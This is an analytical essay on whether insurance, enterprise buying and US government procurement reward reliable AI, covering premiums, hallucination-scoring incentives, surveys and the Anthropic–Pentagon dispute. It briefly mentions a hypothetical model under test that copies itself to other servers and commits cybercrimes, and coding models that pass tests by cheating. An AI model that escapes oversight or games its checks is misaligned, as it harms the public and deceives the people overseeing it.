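Testudo, a Lloyd's coverholder, sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. Its policy is meant for companies that use other firms' generative AI in their operations, such as a retailer with a customer service chatbot. It covers financial losses that AI errors cause to third parties, as well as copyright and defamation claims, injuries, property damage and accidental disclosure of protected data. Testudo promised customers that it would not carry out "invasive, time-consuming audits". It offers reports on a client's exposure and tracks AI lawsuits. These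 can show which uses of AI lead to claims, but probably not whether one retailer's chatbot is more accurate than another's.

When Testudo announced the policy, it said it would not yet insure AI developers, or vendors that customise a general model to build their own product. Its premiums therefore cannot directly pressure the companies that train the models. Other insurers exclude more than Testudo does. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software that uses AI, will not insure the risks of large language models such as ChatGPT and called their outputs "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*.

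Like Testudo, Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder that sells generative AI cover. They are among several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk. A third, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has made testing central to its business. It publishes its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and sells insurance alongside it. Two of its founders came from AI safety. Rune Kvist worked at Anthropic, and Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, which measures what AI models can do, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which they wrote with a colleague.

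Trout and colleagues, in a report that AIUC led, recommend how insurers should use standards of this kind. Before selling a policy, an insurer should find out which standards auditors have checked the customer against, run performance tests, red-team the system to try to make it fail, and where relevant disable parts of it to see how the rest works. The insurer should use the scores in setting the premium and repeat the tests while the policy runs. These are recommendations, not a description of what most insurers do.

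The same report advises insurers to exclude losses that they cannot yet cover safely, such as those from the failure of an upstream model provider. More than 80 per cent of deployments depend on three providers, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not this kind of simultaneous failure, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The advice is prudent, but it weakens the pressure on developers, because faults in a shared model are the ones they are best placed to fix, and under this exclusion those faults would not affect anyone's premium.

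The new policies are small compared with the possible losses. Lewin-Smith told reporters that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that most AI policies apply only to specific risks, many of which an ordinary deployer's older policies may already have covered.

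### What a premium could reward

Testing matters so much because the premium depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. In an example with invented figures, a deployer's AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year about customer refunds and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs $200. The expected loss is 100,000 × 0.01 × $200 = $200,000. The insurer adds 30 per cent for expenses, profit and the chance of a bad year, so the premium is $260,000.

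If the deployer halves its error rate, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the premium to $130,000. That saves it $130,000 a year, so it would gain by paying up to that much for a more reliable system. The insurer can reward reliability this way only if it can tell which customers have lower error rates. If it knows only that half of them err 1 per cent of the time and half 0.5 per cent, it might charge them all $195,000. That would overcharge each careful deployer by $65,000 and undercharge each careless one by the same amount.

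| Arrangement | What the deployer saves each year by halving its errors |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 |
| Full cover, with a premium based on the measured error rate | $130,000 |
| Full cover, with the same premium for everyone | $0 |
| Same premium for everyone, but the deployer pays a quarter of each loss | $25,000 |

The drop from $100,000 to nothing is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Making the deployer pay a quarter of each loss restores only part of the incentive. A flat premium may also drive away careful deployers. One that expects to lose $100,000 a year has little reason to pay $195,000 for cover, and if enough of them leave, the insurer will have to charge the rest close to $260,000.

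A test of 500 decisions would be too small to tell a 1 per cent error rate from 0.5 per cent reliably. In a test of 5,000, systems with those error rates would make about 50 and 25 errors, a large enough difference to tell them apart. If checking each decision costs $2, the larger test costs $10,000, which is a good investment when $130,000 depends on the result. But a deployer with only 5,000 decisions a year would save just $6,500 of its $13,000 premium by halving its errors. That is less than the cost of the test, so insurers will probably charge small businesses a flat rate.

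Test results can also go out of date. If the developer replaces the model in March, a score from January describes a system the deployer no longer uses.

### Trout's framework: when insurance reduces harm

Insurance spreads losses, but it is less clear whether it can also prevent them, since insured companies have less reason to be careful (moral hazard). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares the harm that occurs when a company is insured with the harm that markets, the law and self-interest would allow if it were not. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance of the kind he favours, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He relies mostly on economic theory and does not try to estimate the size of the effects.

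Insurers can counter moral hazard by leaving the customer with part of each loss, adjusting the premium to the risk, monitoring the customer, refusing to cover companies that don't follow safety rules, or denying claims when the customer broke the policy's terms. They can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts prevent more accidents than moral hazard causes.

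His main argument is that this can happen only where companies were taking too little care to begin with. If a company already had good reasons to be careful, insurance could only weaken them. So the first step is to look for distortions that make companies careless, and the second is to ask whether insurers are able and willing to correct them. Trout sorts accidents by who suffers them and how large they are:

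| | Harm to the customer (product accident) | Harm to anyone else (non-product accident) |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer suffers minor harm after following a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces a third party's copyrighted material |
| Large (over $100 million), rare and sudden | An AI coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform, which causes widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

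Trout finds that insurers can do little to reduce product accidents, because informed customers already reward careful sellers. Economic models also differ on whether extra liability helps, and close competitors may already spend too much on safety, as in Tsoy's model.

Trout accepts that insurers can help by providing warranties and certificates where buyers cannot judge the risk. An insurer's certificate is more credible than a seller's own claim because the insurer loses money if the certificate is wrong. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that publishes crash ratings. AI buyers have much the same problem as car buyers had before crash ratings, so insurers may have more to contribute to product reliability than Trout's general conclusion suggests. Kvist and Dattani's company evidently agrees, since it has entered the market for covering routine errors by AI agents.

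The scope is larger for catastrophes that harm third parties, since market pressure does little to prevent them. The company may also be unable to pay for the damage, which lawyers call being judgment-proof.

For example, a hypothetical developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the developer can lose at most its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million. Halving the chance of an accident would prevent $25 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $2.5 million. If it had to insure the full $50 billion at an accurate price, the same improvement would cut its premium by at least $25 million.

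No such developer would buy this insurance voluntarily, since it would pay $50 million or more a year to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. Trout therefore argues for a law that requires cover for catastrophic risks. He cites research on environmental damage, including a study of drilling companies, which found that firms take less care when they could not pay for an accident, and that compulsory insurance can help. The market could not currently supply the cover anyway, since Munich Re's limit of $50 million is a thousandth of the loss in the example.

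Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the AI developers it insures. Each developer would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, because a subsidiary is not independent enough to act as a check.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) uses nuclear power to argue that insurers can price a rare disaster with very little data. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest US government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. The comparison is encouraging, but a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, whereas a company may replace its AI model within months.

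### The lesson of cyber insurance

Insurance against cyberattacks is a less favourable precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would identify the best security measures and charge less to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers did not do this. The market grew, but it did little to make computer systems more secure.

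Insurers had poor data because many companies kept attacks secret and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Few insurers tested a customer's systems in depth. Most sent questionnaires instead, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. Most then based the premium on the customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before, like the deployer with the flat premium in the example.

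Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way. Data on AI losses is scarce and quickly goes out of date, testing requires expertise that most insurers lack, and an insurer that spends heavily on tests may lose customers to one that does not. Testudo's promise of no invasive audits is an early sign that they may be right. They accept that insurers can price some narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance, but they don't think this will extend to broader safety risks.

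Trout replies that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant, since an insurer can stress-test the live system instead of waiting for accidents. He adds that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on certain security measures to require. His argument is strong for common errors that a test can reproduce, but weaker for behaviour that appears only outside the test.

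He also argues that crude premiums still help, because they rise with a company's use of AI and so discourage excessive use. In the invented example, a flat premium of $195,000 works out at $1.95 per decision. That might persuade a deployer to hand fewer decisions to AI, but the charge is the same for reliable and unreliable systems, so crude premiums may slow the spread of AI without favouring better systems.

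Schwarcz, Wolff and Trout all warn that an insurer may find a good lawyer cheaper than a safer product, because it pays for legal liability, not for harm as such. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. As a result, the company learned less about what had gone wrong.

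Insurance could similarly discourage AI companies from recording safety problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could strengthen the industry's voluntary safety accord, according to Hindustan Times. In his example, an insurer might refuse to cover executives because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives might respond by fixing such problems, or by making sure that nobody wrote them down. Trout proposes a legal duty to disclose incidents, while Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require both incident reports and safety tests without waiting for insurers.

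A 2026 report by RAND, a US think tank, is about a more basic problem, whether companies can get cover at all. RAND describes an "emerging mismatch between rapid enterprise adoption of AI and the fragmented market" for insuring it. It also warns that AI losses do not fit existing types of insurance, which leads to disputes about what a policy covers. If a deployer cannot tell whether its insurer will pay, the premium can hardly guide its choice of model.

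### What an exclusion does to the deployer

An exclusion does not reward reliable AI, because it removes good and bad systems alike from the policy. But it also returns the risk to the deployer, which can change what the deployer buys. The refund business saved nothing by halving its errors under silent cover with a flat premium, but would save $100,000 a year without insurance. An exclusion could therefore give a deployer a stronger reason to buy a reliable system than the silent cover it replaces, though a weaker one than a premium based on good tests.

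This benefit disappears if the deployer can avoid the loss in another way, such as adding a disclaimer, counting on few customers to sue, or no longer using AI for the task. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts that exclusions will lead companies to adopt less AI, which would reduce errors without improving any model. If a small business loses its cover and then causes serious harm, it may be unable to pay, so the victim bears the loss.

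Lam of Verisk defends exclusions by arguing that without them some insurers would refuse to cover a company at all. That may be true, and exclusions would then keep the company insured against fires and falls. But the company would still have to judge its AI system with its own small tests, because an insurer that does not pay for AI errors has no reason to measure them.

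## What companies say they want from a model and what they buy

Companies that get no test results from an insurer have to judge a model themselves. TechTarget's *How to evaluate LLMs for enterprise use cases* (an LLM is a large language model) recommends testing models on the buyer's own documents and measuring how often they make false statements, whether they answer similar questions consistently, and what each finished task costs, including retries and human review. Gartner's *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek* lists accuracy, safety and cost as criteria, and warns against choosing on cost alone.

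This is advice about what companies should want. Surveys and payment records come closer to what they actually do.

### Surveys and their sponsors

Most surveys on this subject come from firms with a financial interest in the answer. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published one in July 2025 (Menlo Ventures, 2025) and a larger one that December in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). Dataiku, which sells software for running and switching between different developers' models, commissioned a survey from the Harris Poll.

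| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | 150 technical leaders at large companies and funded start-ups | Did you change models in the past year? | 11% changed developer, 66% moved to a newer model from the same developer, 23% did neither |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | 495 US business decision-makers | How much of your AI work uses each model? | Estimated share of spending: Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |
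| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 senior executives at very large companies | Which developers do you use and pay? | OpenAI has about 56% of spending; 78% use its models in production and 44% use Anthropic's |
| Dataiku, for 2026 | 600 chief information officers worldwide | Have you ever switched language models, and why? | 55% had switched, mainly to cut costs |

Each venture firm found that a company it had invested in was leading. Their samples differed, so this need not be bias. Wang and colleagues surveyed a non-random sample of companies with at least $500 million in revenue and left out AI coding start-ups. Menlo weighted the answers it received by the scale of each company's AI applications and checked them against published accounts. Both firms agree that Anthropic was gaining quickly.

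The surveys also give different figures for switching, but Menlo asked about one year and Dataiku asked about any time. Some companies may also have told Dataiku they had switched when they had only moved from one OpenAI model to another. On Menlo's figures, 77 per cent of companies changed models during the year, but only one in seven of those went to another developer.

The sponsors disagree more seriously about why companies switch. Menlo concluded that they do it for performance, not price. Within a month of Anthropic releasing Claude 4, 45 per cent of its customers were using the new Sonnet model, while use of Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83 to 16 per cent. But if a new model costs about the same as the old one, moving to it is weak evidence that customers would pay more for better answers. Dataiku found that cost was the main reason, but it has a commercial interest in that finding because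 it sells products that make switching easy.

In Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, companies cited four considerations almost equally often: security and safety (46 per cent), price (44), performance (42) and expanded capabilities (41). A buyer who chose security and safety may have been thinking of leaked customer data rather than a model that admits when it doesn't know something. Similarly, "performance" could mean accuracy, speed or success on harder tasks.

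Wang and colleagues come closest to showing demand for reliability. In their survey, 54 per cent of executives said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI. One reason they gave was that accuracy and explainability increased their trust. The survey also found that 65 per cent preferred to buy from established software companies where possible, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Buyers partly rely on their trust in a familiar supplier instead of testing its model.

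Other findings suggest that many companies buy quickly and with little to compare against. Tully and colleagues estimate that 47 per cent of the AI deals companies explore end in use, compared with 25 per cent for other software, and that 27 per cent of spending on AI applications starts with purchases by individual employees. They take both figures as signs of strong demand, and write that AI's immediate value can "short-circuit standard procurement processes". Wang and colleagues recall that software developers did not know what a better product than Microsoft Copilot looked like until they tried a rival, Cursor, after which their satisfaction with Copilot dropped 48 points.

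Sellers can even lose business because of strict accuracy requirements. Tully and colleagues report that start-ups took 91 per cent of the market for AI in finance and operations. They say this is because demands for accuracy slow down established companies such as Intuit, which makes the accounting program QuickBooks. The amounts are still small, and Menlo has invested in one of these start-ups. The start-ups' products may be accurate enough.

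There seems to be no official survey that asks companies why they chose one model over another.

### What companies pay for

Ramp, which provides company credit cards and bill payment, counts how many of its business customers pay each AI developer, so its figures don't depend on people describing their own behaviour. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) gives figures for October 2026, and its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gives them for October 2025.

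| Share of Ramp's business customers paying | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI company | 44.8% | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 35.8% | 40.6% |

The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that Ramp's index counts paying companies, not how much they spend, and leans heavily towards the United States. Ramp's customer base has also grown, which could have changed the mix of companies. Ramp sells a tool for managing AI spending, so it benefits when customers worry about cost.

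OpenAI's share rose along with Anthropic's, so Anthropic's gain did not come from OpenAI's customers leaving, at least on balance. In October 2026 their combined share was 85.4 per cent, although only 56.8 per cent of companies paid for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent of companies must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, had earlier put the overlap at 16 per cent, up from 8 per cent the year before. Adding a second supplier penalises the first only mildly, although a company that pays both may still move most of its work from one to the other.

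Companies can switch AI developers fairly easily. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, describe switching costs as low and models as largely undifferentiated. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* says that customers have the stronger negotiating position and that AI developers' contracts are not very restrictive, though this comes from conversations with businesses. Dataiku, however, argues that replacing a model built deep into a company's software can take significant work. Easy switching should help companies select for reliability, because they can quickly drop an error-prone model. But if the leading models are nearly interchangeable, they may not differ much in reliability. Narayanan and Kapur also expect developers to make leaving harder by selling more of the software built around their models.

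One per cent of Ramp's business customers account for 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. They are mainly venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services. The typical company in this group spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company overall spends $16.32. In October 2026, engineering teams made 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A developer that prioritises its largest sources of revenue will therefore care more about what programmers want than about what an airline wants from a customer service chatbot.

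Customer service's share of assigned spending grew from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. But Ramp expects customer service departments to choose cheaper, faster models over the strongest ones. These departments deal directly with the public, so a mistake like Air Canada's is most likely to occur there.

Price limits what companies will buy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* calls Anthropic's Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market in July 2026. In its first month, however, Fable made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of what they spent there. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 25 per cent of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp concludes that the extra performance was not worth the price. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions Fable's terms on retaining customers'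 data as another obstacle.

The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* (2026) describes US companies paying the Chinese developer DeepSeek directly and sending their data through its platform. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had warned of security risks. DeepSeek's V4 was weaker than the best Western models but much cheaper.

Yet the developers' strongest models took 69.5 per cent of spending on Ramp in October. According to Ramp's *Why low-cost AI models haven't slowed down American AI companies*, most companies that buy cheap models are also spending more on expensive ones. They may be doing what TechTarget advises, using cheap models for routine tasks and stronger ones where precision matters. If so, the market rewards accuracy for some tasks and low cost for others. In the arithmetic market that charged by the token, low cost came with a collapse in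 accuracy.

### Does Anthropic's growth show a reward for reliability?

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded developer, so its success could be a sign that companies reward careful AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year, up from fewer than 1,000.

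Coding is the strongest rival explanation. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had 54 per cent of the coding market in late 2025 and OpenAI 21 per cent. If coding made up half of all spending on language models, it would supply 27 points of Anthropic's 40 per cent overall share. The remaining 13 points would give Anthropic 26 per cent of the other half, compared with 33 per cent for OpenAI. On these estimates, OpenAI would lead outside coding if coding took more than about 39 per cent of spending. Wang and colleagues also found OpenAI ahead in general chatbots, searching company knowledge and customer support, and Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis.

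However, coding ability and reliability overlap. When a program crashes, programmers can see within minutes that the model made a mistake, whereas a reader may miss an error in a summary. Anthropic's lead may partly come from companies choosing models whose code works. It is much weaker evidence that companies reward honesty, since some coding models pass tests by cheating.

Cloud contracts may also have helped. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through accounts they already have, and the cloud company sends the bill. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that these sales rose from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. But Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the share at 47 per cent for 2025, when all of it came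 through Amazon and Google. Cloud sales grew about as fast as direct sales in 2026, so convenience explains the earlier growth better than the latest surge.

Price probably held Anthropic back. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* attributes Anthropic's rise to its coding tool, its office agent Cowork, and the public support it won in a dispute with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. That support may have rewarded the company for being cautious, but it isn't evidence of how often Claude is wrong.

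Anthropic also kept growing when its service got worse. In April 2026, around the time of the quality problems in Claude Code, Claude's users faced frequent outages and usage limits and grew less happy with its results. That month, 34.4 per cent of companies on Ramp paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3 per cent paid for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led. This is evidence against a simple link between reliability and sales, though these figures would not show whether some customers used Claude less without cancelling.

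Anthropic's revenue growth later slowed, from about 147 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 per cent in the third, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice than their rivals, and thinks the better-liked Opus 5.5 will reverse it. If he is right, customers respond to quality within months. But Ramp attributes a similar slowdown across the market to falling prices.

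Total revenue cannot separate these explanations. More detailed data could:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Coding ability | Each developer's share of spending outside engineering teams. Ramp now records spending by department. |
| Cloud contracts | Spending on Claude by Microsoft's cloud customers before and after Microsoft began selling it, compared with Amazon's and Google's customers over the same months. |
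| Price | Use of a model before and after a price change, when the model itself stays the same. |
| Popularity | New subscriptions in the weeks around the dispute, among companies with and without software engineers. |
| Reliability | Use of a model before and after its error rate changes, when its price and abilities stay the same. |

The decline in Claude Code's quality would be a good test of whether companies choose models for reliability, because Ramp can track some companies' token use by the day. If companies moved their coding to OpenAI during those weeks and returned after the repair, that would be much better evidence than a year of growth.

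### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A company that does want reliable answers can still choose the wrong model if it goes by published test scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to state false birthdays at least a fifth of the time, even if the text contains no errors.

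The proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. The recognition task is a quiz with equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, in which the model's own probabilities decide which it marks as true. The model's rate of writing false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the quiz. If it misjudges 10 per cent of the quiz, at least about 20 per cent of what it writes will be false.

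A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and developers could teach it to do so in later training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says "I don't know" has none. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, though it was told to answer only if it knew.

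Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to train models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, which asks difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests coding. It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring, because a few separate tests for false statements would not outweigh them. Their explanation is a little convenient for OpenAI, since developers choose which scores to advertise and could penalise guessing in their own training. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite several training methods that have reduced false statements despite the scoring.

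### How much a wrong answer has to cost

Suppose a company tries two models on 1,000 factual questions. One is cautious and often declines to answer, while the other almost always guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 220 | 260 | 520 |
| Guessing model | 240 | 750 | 10 |

An accuracy ranking would put the guessing model first, by 24 per cent to 22. Per 1,000 questions, it gives 20 more right answers than the cautious model, but also 490 more wrong ones (750 against 260). If an unanswered question is worth nothing, the cautious model is the better purchase once a wrong answer costs more than about 4 per cent (20 ÷ 490) of what a right one is worth. If each right answer saves the company $5, the threshold is about 20 cents per wrong answer.

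| Cost of each wrong answer | Value of the cautious model | Value of the guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,100 | $1,200 |
| $0.20 | $1,048 | $1,050 |
| $1 | $840 | $450 |
| $5 | −$200 | −$2,550 |

If each mistake costs $5, the company should buy neither model. The cautious model is worth having only if a wrong answer costs less than about 85 per cent of the value of a right one, and the guessing model only if it costs less than 32 per cent. An airline that saves about C$1 per correct chatbot answer and loses an average of C$16 each time the chatbot misleads a customer could use neither model for questions this hard.

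The 4 per cent figure leaves out the cost of unanswered questions, and a cautious model is harder to sell when employees have to do the work it declines. If each unanswered question takes $1 of an employee's time, the cautious model's 510 extra refusals cost $510, and the guessing model's 20 extra right answers are worth another $100. The cautious model is then the better buy only if each wrong answer costs more than $610 ÷ 490, or about $1.24.

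Buyers also have to notice the wrong answers. If a mistake costs $1 but the company finds only one in ten, mistakes appear to cost 10 cents each. That is below the break-even point of 20 cents, so the company would choose the guessing model and end up $390 worse off per 1,000 questions than with the cautious one.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Some newer tests, such as AA-Omniscience from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, deduct points for wrong answers. If a test took off one point for each wrong answer, the cautious model in the example would score 220 − 260 = −40 and the guessing model 240 − 750 = −510, which reverses the accuracy ranking.

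It is unknown whether such tests have changed what companies buy. Payment records don't show why a company chose a model, and the results that Menlo, Andreessen Horowitz and Dataiku report don't link buyers' choices to how often a model says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 AI Index, an annual review of the field, which found that tests for false statements "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". But that finding was about researchers, and it predates the newest tests.

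A study could look for models whose rank changes a lot when wrong answers lose points, then check whether business spending on them changed after the new ranking came out. But experience with a model may matter more than published scores. Tully and colleagues predict that models tuned to do well on tests will soon lose their users, but that too depends on users finding the errors.

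## The US government as a buyer of AI models

Private companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a model, but the US government has set out its requirements for AI in orders and contract terms. The government is also the world's largest purchaser, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, so developers have a reason to pay attention to those requirements.

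In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to lift two limits on what the military could do with Claude.

### What the order and the memorandum require

The text of Executive Order 14319 appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Trump argues there that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) has led developers to sacrifice accuracy. One of his examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. He sets two principles:

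1. Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and objectively, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality. A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

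Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the principles. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, came out three weeks late, on 11 December. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI".

The memorandum covers every language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the new rules in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

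Every vendor must supply the developer's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask how the model scores on honesty and accuracy when questions are ambiguous.

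Many agencies buy models through resellers. OMB concedes that what such a vendor can supply, or change, depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

Trump's order also requires a vendor to pay the cost of removing its system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time. The order does not cap that cost, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts limit most damages to about a year's fees.

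### How an agency would check for truthfulness

OMB does not set a maximum error rate or require a standard test or an outside examiner. The agency buying the model reads the vendor's documents and decides whether they are good enough. Any accuracy scores come from the vendor's own tests, and the agency gets detailed scores only if it asks. After that, it relies on employees to notice false answers and report them.

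An analysis in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for leaving the test of truthfulness unclear, and the administration for exempting existing contracts. The last criticism seems a little strong, since OMB tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and to do so before extending them.

A federal agency could check much more than a hospital or a small law firm can. It could test each competing model on 5,000 questions from the agency's own files and publish the results. If it deducted points for wrong answers, it would reward models that admit uncertainty. OMB neither requires nor forbids this.

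The penalty for false answers is weaker than it looks. OMB tells agencies to support terminating a contract when the vendor "refuses to take corrective action in identified cases of noncompliance". A vendor could therefore keep its contract by correcting each reported false answer, without lowering the model's overall error rate.

### Does a neutrality clause reward agreement?

Critics fear that developers will take "neutral" to mean whatever the current administration believes. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, called ideological neutrality in AI "really just unworkable" and predicted that leading developers would change "their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment", according to The American Bazaar.

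The order gives this worry some basis, because its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an employee at a labour agency asks a model what researchers have found about unconscious bias in hiring. A truthful answer would describe the findings and the disputes about them, but an official could read any answer that takes the concept seriously as a breach. A developer facing an uncapped bill might prefer its model to say little on the subject. User complaints could have the same effect, because people are more likely to report an answer they disagree with than a flattering one.

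The administration replies that bias was already making models inaccurate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against ideology pursued "at the cost of accuracy". Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but is obliged not to buy models that put an agenda before the truth. A vendor can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its model's instructions, specifications or test results, so the rule does not force every developer to adopt one view.

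The disclosure option is the best part of this reply, because it asks developers to be open about their judgements without telling them which to hold. It would be more reassuring if someone other than the agency decided when an answer was ideological. Comparing models' answers on disputed subjects before and after the order would show whether developers have shifted towards the administration's views, but such published comparisons are hard to find.

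### Two limits on the military's use of Claude

Most of what the public knows about the Anthropic dispute comes from court papers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the commercial product. The military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

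The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on the Department's systems.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

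Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based his refusal partly on reliability. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also objected on moral and legal grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

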